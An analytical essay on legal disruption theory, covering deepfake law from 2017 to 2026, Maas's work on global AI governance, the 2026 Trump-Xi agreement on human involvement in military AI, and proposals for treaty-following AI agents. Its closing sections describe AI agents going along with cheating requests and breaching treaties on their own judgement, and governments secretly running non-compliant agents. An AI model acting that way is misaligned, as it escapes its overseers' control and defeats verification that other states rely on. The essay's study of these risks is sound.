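A legislature can in principle resolve almost any difficulty by changing legal definitions. If AI systems are neither agents nor objects, it could create a third category. In practice, precedent, old metaphors and ordinary people's sense of what words mean all limit what lawmakers will consider. Politics limits them too. A technology may favour powerful groups, spread so easily that a ban would be pointless, or become entrenched before anyone understands its effects. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer argues that AI research is also hard to regulate because people can do it inconspicuously, in many places and in separate pieces, and because outsiders may not be able to see how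 the result works.

Cyberweapons are the main example in the 2020 article. Many scholars and officials wanted a treaty on cyberwarfare, but there was none. It is hard to prove who launched an attack or to check whether a state has given up its weapons, so traditional arms control methods work poorly for cyberweapons. Liu and colleagues count this as a case where the disruption was recognised but legal development failed, which makes destruction the more likely result next time.

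Erosion can also happen in stages. A government bans a technology after a public scare, finds that people ignore the ban, and replaces it with restrictions, which it then relaxes until the law endorses what people do anyway. This pattern has been compared with Prohibition in the United States.

The American judiciary's attempt to write rules for AI may be an early case of erosion. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the work has stalled over the burden on litigators and how to define AI, and that officials are slowly moving towards shelving it. But shelving the project would not yet amount to a sustained failure, and the existing rules may be adequate.

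A sceptic could object that political deadlock doesn't disrupt law. If states refuse to sign a cyberweapons treaty, the law of treaties is working normally and the problem is with governments. Liu and colleagues reply in a footnote that the source may be political, but the effects can carry over to the legitimacy of existing legal instruments. This is plausible, since people may lose respect for the law of war if it offers no useful rules for a common kind of attack. But this is a prediction about public opinion, and they offer no evidence for it. They also list deadlock among the causes of the default outcome, so the line between that outcome and erosion is unclear.

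Decline, the more severe form of destruction, weakens the authority of law in general. It could happen if technology let many people evade or defy the law. The paper's examples are encryption that frustrates government surveillance, 3D-printed guns, and printed patterns that stop a camera's software from recognising a person. It presents all this as speculative and notes that in many areas new technology, apparently including AI, seems to help the state more than its opponents.

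That admission only partly weakens the case for decline. A government with excellent surveillance may be much more powerful but no more bound by law. The authors also use "decline" for the spread of regulatory power to private bodies, such as the companies that write the internet's code. That spread could happen even while the state grew stronger. The platforms that Ződi and Bódig describe are a more convincing example of it than printed guns.

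### Deepfakes from 2017 to 2026

Deepfakes have produced every response in the model. The new affordance, which appeared in 2017, let amateurs make realistic recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did or said. Film studios and forgers could already do some of this. Demonstrations soon made the political uses obvious, and in 2018 a Belgian political party circulated a fake video of Donald Trump.

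Legal development came quickly. In the summer of 2019, Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law to cover faked images, a simple correction to a rule that was too narrow. That autumn, California banned deceptive recordings of candidates in the run-up to elections, and China issued rules against deepfakes and fake news. Liu and colleagues thought these laws were too narrow because crude editing can mislead people as well as AI can, and AI can produce false text as easily as false video.

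In 2024 California extended the period around elections in which deceptive material was illegal, and required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez struck down both measures. He held that the restriction on speakers violated freedom of speech and that the duty on platforms conflicted with a federal statute protecting them from liability for what users post.

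Whether this case counts as destruction depends on whether one thinks California's laws were justified, which can't be settled using the model. Under the model, the case looks like erosion because lawmakers saw a need and could not meet it, but a court enforcing the constitution is hardly a failure of law.

By contrast, Congress legislated against sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

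Automated detection is a form of displacement, because a platform that filters out fakes has less need of a law against them. Liu and colleagues warned in 2020 that relying on detectors would commit regulators to an arms race they were badly placed to win. Later evidence supports that warning. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of performance was about 50% lower for video than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic experts.

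Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. If nobody could trust a recording, courts and governments would find it much harder to establish facts. This is the closest deepfakes come to causing decline. The evidence that this tactic works is mixed. In survey experiments for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians gained support by calling a real scandal fake when people had read about it but not when they had seen it on video.

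The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested what this regulation had achieved. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. The low rate of disclosure suggests that voluntary disclosure is not working, though it does not show that campaigns broke the law, because not every state requires a label, or that voters believed what they saw.

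### Describing and predicting

The history above uses the model descriptively. It starts from what legislatures and courts treated as problems, sexual images and elections, so it doesn't require deciding whether the legislators were right. The model can also be used predictively, to find disruptions they missed. Doubt about genuine recordings is a good candidate, because most of the laws target people who make or spread fakes and do little for someone whose real video nobody believes.

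Liu and colleagues offer three standards for judging whether lawmakers *ought* to act, and these lead to different conclusions here. If the standard is California's own goal, and that goal was to protect elections, the case for acting depends on whether deepfakes threaten them, and the evidence so far is thin. The second standard, taken from Brownsword, is protecting the basic conditions of social life. These presumably include some shared way of establishing what happened, which would justify early precautions even while the harm is small. The third is ordinary political principles, and someone who cares most about free speech might conclude that California's laws were the greater danger.

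The predictive use may at least help people see what they disagree about. For example, experiments could help resolve a dispute over whether voters are fooled, but not one over how much deception a free society should tolerate.

### Which response will follow?

Liu and colleagues concede that their model does not indicate which response a disruption will bring. They presume that some conditions favour one response over another, but leave identifying those conditions to later work.

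Their own example of drones shows the difficulty. Drones create a need for new rules on liability and privacy (development), give the police a better means of surveillance (displacement), and help gangs smuggle drugs (destruction). By their own account, it is unclear how these three effects will interact. Because the model allows every outcome at once, it cannot be wrong about any of them.

The article's discussion of erosion implies that law will struggle where a technology spreads easily, benefits powerful groups and is well established before its effects are clear. In 2019 an analyst could have used these criteria to predict that law would fail to control deepfakes, since anyone could download the software. That prediction would have been roughly right about American election deepfakes but wrong about legislation on sexual deepfakes, although the technology was much the same.

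The difference seems to have come from the law already in place. American courts protect political speech very strongly, while few people defend publishing intimate images without consent. Virginia also had a statute that it could extend. These facts were available in 2019, and none of them concerned AI. This fits Jones and Kaminski's criticism that earlier legal choices determine how disruptive a technology turns out to be. To predict the response to the next technology, an analyst would probably do better to start with the constitution and existing statutes than with a list of its capabilities.

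## Maas's work on global AI governance

In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Maas introduced the categories of development, displacement and destruction, and asked which of them AI would bring to international law. He expected destruction in key areas. The joint article, published a year later, avoids this kind of prediction.

Maas argued that technology changes a legal situation directly when it creates new entities or allows new behaviour, and indirectly when it shifts incentives or values. He thought states could in principle handle many of AI's challenges by patching the law. AI might also help to enforce compliance, though he saw little prospect of an "automated international law". But he expected patching to fail in practice. Technical and political obstacles would keep legal gaps open. AI would also give powerful states strategic capabilities that weakened their reasons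 for joining or obeying international regimes, and some regimes might become obsolete.

The argument is stronger for international law than for domestic law. A parliament can impose a rule on companies that dislike it, but a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, and the states that expect to gain most from a new weapon have the least reason to accept limits on it.

Some international lawyers think there are fewer gaps than this suggests. Hopster and Maas cite Kristen Eichensehr's argument that disputes over whether existing international law covers a new technology are often settled in favour of existing law. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) quote Talita Dias's point that international law binds states whatever tools they use. Both points count against the claim about gaps but not the claim about incentives, because a government can admit that a rule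 applies to it and still break it.

### From law to governance

Maas submitted his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, in September 2020, the month the joint article came out. It replaces legal disruption with a wider idea, governance disruption, in which technology changes the substance, processes or political foundations of governance. These changes can be helpful. For example, a government that can use AI to count a rival's missile silos in satellite photographs might sign a treaty it previously could not have verified. Maas says such tools could change how much cooperation is possible, but states could also use them to contest international rules.

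He combined this with two other ideas, sociotechnical change and regime complexity. Sociotechnical change is change in behaviour, relationships or institutions that comes with the use of a technology. AI's abilities and uses keep changing, so a treaty about AI will need repeated adjustment, and it will often be unclear whether states need a new one. Regime complexity means that many institutions with overlapping powers deal with the same issue. Maas thought that this had changed which agreements were viable, and that a scattered set of informal bodies might now be easier to create than one comprehensive treaty.

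Regime complexity raises the question of whether AI would make international law more or less coherent. Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, considers three ways of automating it: AI could help to write rules and settle disputes, it could monitor and enforce compliance, or technical controls on behaviour could replace international law. He then lists ten roles for AI, some of which could make the law more coherent and others less. AI might be a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals where separate regimes need to agree, or it might create new divisions between them. Even modest automation could resolve fragmentation or speed it up. AI could also weaken the legal order by changing values or by serving as an "asymmetric weapon".

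This list is too broad to be much use for prediction. The effects probably depend largely on who owns the tools. Governments that shared one system for finding conflicts between treaties could remove some of those conflicts. But if each foreign ministry trained its own system on the precedents it preferred, lawyers would have more arguments for reading the same treaty differently.

### When values change too

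In 2023 Maas revised the approach with Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher at Utrecht University. They object to models that link only technology and law. A lawyer can use such a model to find that a rule no longer fits, but deciding what the rule should now protect takes ethical judgement, and the relevant values may also be changing. Ethicists study how technology and morality shape each other but often leave out regulation. Their "technology triad" combines technology, values and law in one model.

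This lets an analyst follow indirect effects. For instance, if governments automate legal decisions, people may come to value speed more and transparency less, so technology would have changed their values by first changing the law. Technology can also affect the law indirectly, by changing what people care about so that an existing law loses its purpose.

Hopster and Maas use privacy as their historical case. Digital technology made the idea of privacy as secrecy somewhat less appealing, and an ethicist using a two-way model might have predicted that society would give up on privacy. Hopster and Maas argue that regulation redirected this change in Europe. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive. The GDPR was meant to preserve privacy, but in practice it protects something closer to an "appropriate flow" of information, in which a doctor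 may send a patient's records to a specialist but not to an advertiser.

The case is plausible, but Hopster and Maas call it incomplete, and they give no evidence that the GDPR changed what Europeans mean by privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had argued in 2004 that privacy means the appropriate flow of information, and the 1995 Data Protection Directive already restricted the reuse of personal data for new purposes. The GDPR may therefore have confirmed a change that was well under way.

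Their other case is generative AI, which put pressure on the EU's draft AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. A chatbot has so many possible uses that its provider can hardly foresee the risks, so rules aimed at particular applications did not fully cover such systems.

Generative AI also unsettles ideas on which the law relies, such as creativity and inventiveness in intellectual property law. If anyone can produce pictures in a given artist's style, people may start to value creativity differently, and legislators would have to decide whether to protect human creativity in particular. People also get less credit for passing on a model's good answer, though they still deserve blame for passing on a bad one. As more jobs consist of supervising AI, Hopster and Maas expect workers to find it harder to claim achievements as their own, which might eventually call for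 changes in employment law. They recommend public debate about the purpose of regulating generative AI.

The EU has since dealt with the problem of many uses by regulating general-purpose models separately from their applications in the final AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

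Legislators can use the triad to see that they need to take a position on creativity, but not to decide which position to take. In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025) point out that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Changes in values are hard to fit into that definition. Smartphones, for example, changed how available people expect one another to be online, and it is difficult to say whether that was a harm. Marchiori and colleagues doubt that regulation can always deal with such effects and suggest new institutions and public debate instead. That seems sensible, but it leaves much of the problem to politics.

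### One institution or many

Maas reworked his dissertation into a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, writes that Maas again examines AI through the three lenses of sociotechnical change, governance disruption and regime complexity.

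In discussing sociotechnical change, Maas separates computational techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications of those capabilities and the resulting effects on society. Like Balkin, he wants regulators to focus on the social effects. He sorts the problems into six kinds: ethical challenges, security threats, risks to physical safety, structural changes, common benefits and disruption of governance itself. He thinks regulators should identify the kind they face before choosing a remedy.

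A military targeting system shows why this could help. If the system might mistake a bus for a tank, the problem is physical safety, and better testing may solve it. If it lets one army act so fast that its rival feels forced to automate too, the problem is structural. Better testing would not reduce that pressure to automate, and might increase it by making the system more attractive.

Maas argues that AI governance will have to fit in among existing regimes for trade, human rights, civil aviation, telecommunications and many other fields. He expects many institutions rather than one central body. He thinks this is preferable because different bodies can try different rules, the whole system would not fail if an interest group captured one of them, and ideas can come from outside the main powers.

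Rayón-Viña admires the framework but doubts that many governments could use it. Sorting problems by kind takes analytical skill and coordination between departments, and many administrations are short of specialised staff. Maas looks to networks of experts to help, but Rayón-Viña finds little on who would pay for or supervise them. She also thinks he says too little about who gains and loses from each reform, and about why those who profit from secrecy or speed would agree to restrain themselves.

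This last criticism is directly relevant to forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give the answer one wants. Critics of regime complexity say that it favours powerful states, which can afford to send lawyers to every institution and can leave any that displeases them. The flexibility Maas describes overlaps with the forum shopping these critics describe, because both depend on having other institutions to turn to.

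Weaker states can change forums too. Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so a single government can hold them up. In December 2023, states that wanted faster progress took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, and won a resolution. This got the weaker states a hearing, but such a resolution doesn't bind the states that are building the weapons.

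A single institution wouldn't necessarily do better, because powerful states could refuse to join it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the United States, one of the two most important members, would stay out. Maas's prediction that there will be many institutions is therefore well supported. Whether they are preferable, as he claims, seems to depend on the problem. Countries can learn from one another's experiments with rules on hiring software, and a failed experiment does limited damage. But if one badly governed AI system could start a war, everyone's safety would depend on the forum with the weakest rules.

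### The agreement in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, which his government calls "super intelligence" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent gave more than one version of what the leaders had agreed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second commitment is much narrower, because most uses of AI in war, such as picking out one vehicle or jamming one radar, are not major operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets. Udinmwen (2026), in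 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

In an earlier, clearer agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that this appeared in a White House statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

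A spoken promise between governments can be legally binding. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But the minister had written down what he said, whereas Bessent's two versions leave it unclear what Trump and Xi promised.

The episode partly contradicts Maas's 2019 prediction. The two states with the most to gain from military AI apparently saw some value in restraint, probably because neither wants a machine to start a war. This also partly answers Rayón-Viña's question about why powerful actors would accept limits. However, the promise restricts them very little, since both can still build whatever they like and nobody has described a way to check compliance. A government that had lost interest in binding law could easily make the same promise.

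In the legal disruption model, this is at most the beginning of legal development, though it could become more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two countries will map out an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include a more precise version of this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. A channel could help with accidents and misunderstandings, but it would do less about the pressure on each country to match the other's automation. Maas's sorting of problems is useful here.

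### AI agents that follow treaties

Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed making promises about AI more believable by using treaty-following AI agents. Such an agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they required it to break a designated treaty. Before acting, it would reason about whether the treaty allowed the action. The idea adapts "law-following AI", an approach for domestic law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Maas, published the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

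Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law. A soldier or official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution abroad. An AI agent may have no such reasons to hold back. They cite experiments in which people who delegated a task found ways to get dishonest results without explicitly asking for them, and in which machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. An AI agent might also break a treaty without any order because it judged that this would help its government. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

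Treaty-following agents might also reduce the need for inspections, which have blocked arms control agreements in the past because they can reveal military secrets. If the treaty's limits are built into the agent, inspectors may have less to check.

The proposal is mainly a form of displacement, because it automates compliance but keeps the treaty as a text that people can read and amend. It also resembles replacement, because an official can't make the agent do something forbidden, much as the driver of Brownsword's golf cart can't make the cart do so. Its purpose, however, is legal development, since states might sign treaties they would otherwise think unenforceable. If it worked, it would also make destruction less likely.

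This is a change from 2019, when Maas thought automated international law unlikely. Maas and Olasunkanmi explain that earlier scepticism was reasonable when programmers had to translate law into code by hand. Current models learn from text and can work with a treaty in ordinary language. The agents could apply the usual rules of treaty interpretation, or states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. States would answer for what their agents did, under an updated reading of existing rules on state responsibility, and the agents would not become legal persons.

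*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that all this assumes an agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. That is a fair challenge to the agent's reliability, but its owner may be the harder problem. A government that controls an agent's software could retrain it or secretly run a second set of agents that follow no treaty. A rival would then want to know which agents were running and how they were configured, which would again require inspections. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that attackers could tamper with agents, and they make their case conditional on solving the remaining technical, legal and political problems. They also leave aside agents that private companies deploy.

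A treaty-following agent also needs a treaty to follow. Suppose a commander told such an agent to launch a small drone raid without further approval. The agent would have to refuse under Bessent's first version of the Shenzhen agreement, but it could probably go ahead under his second.
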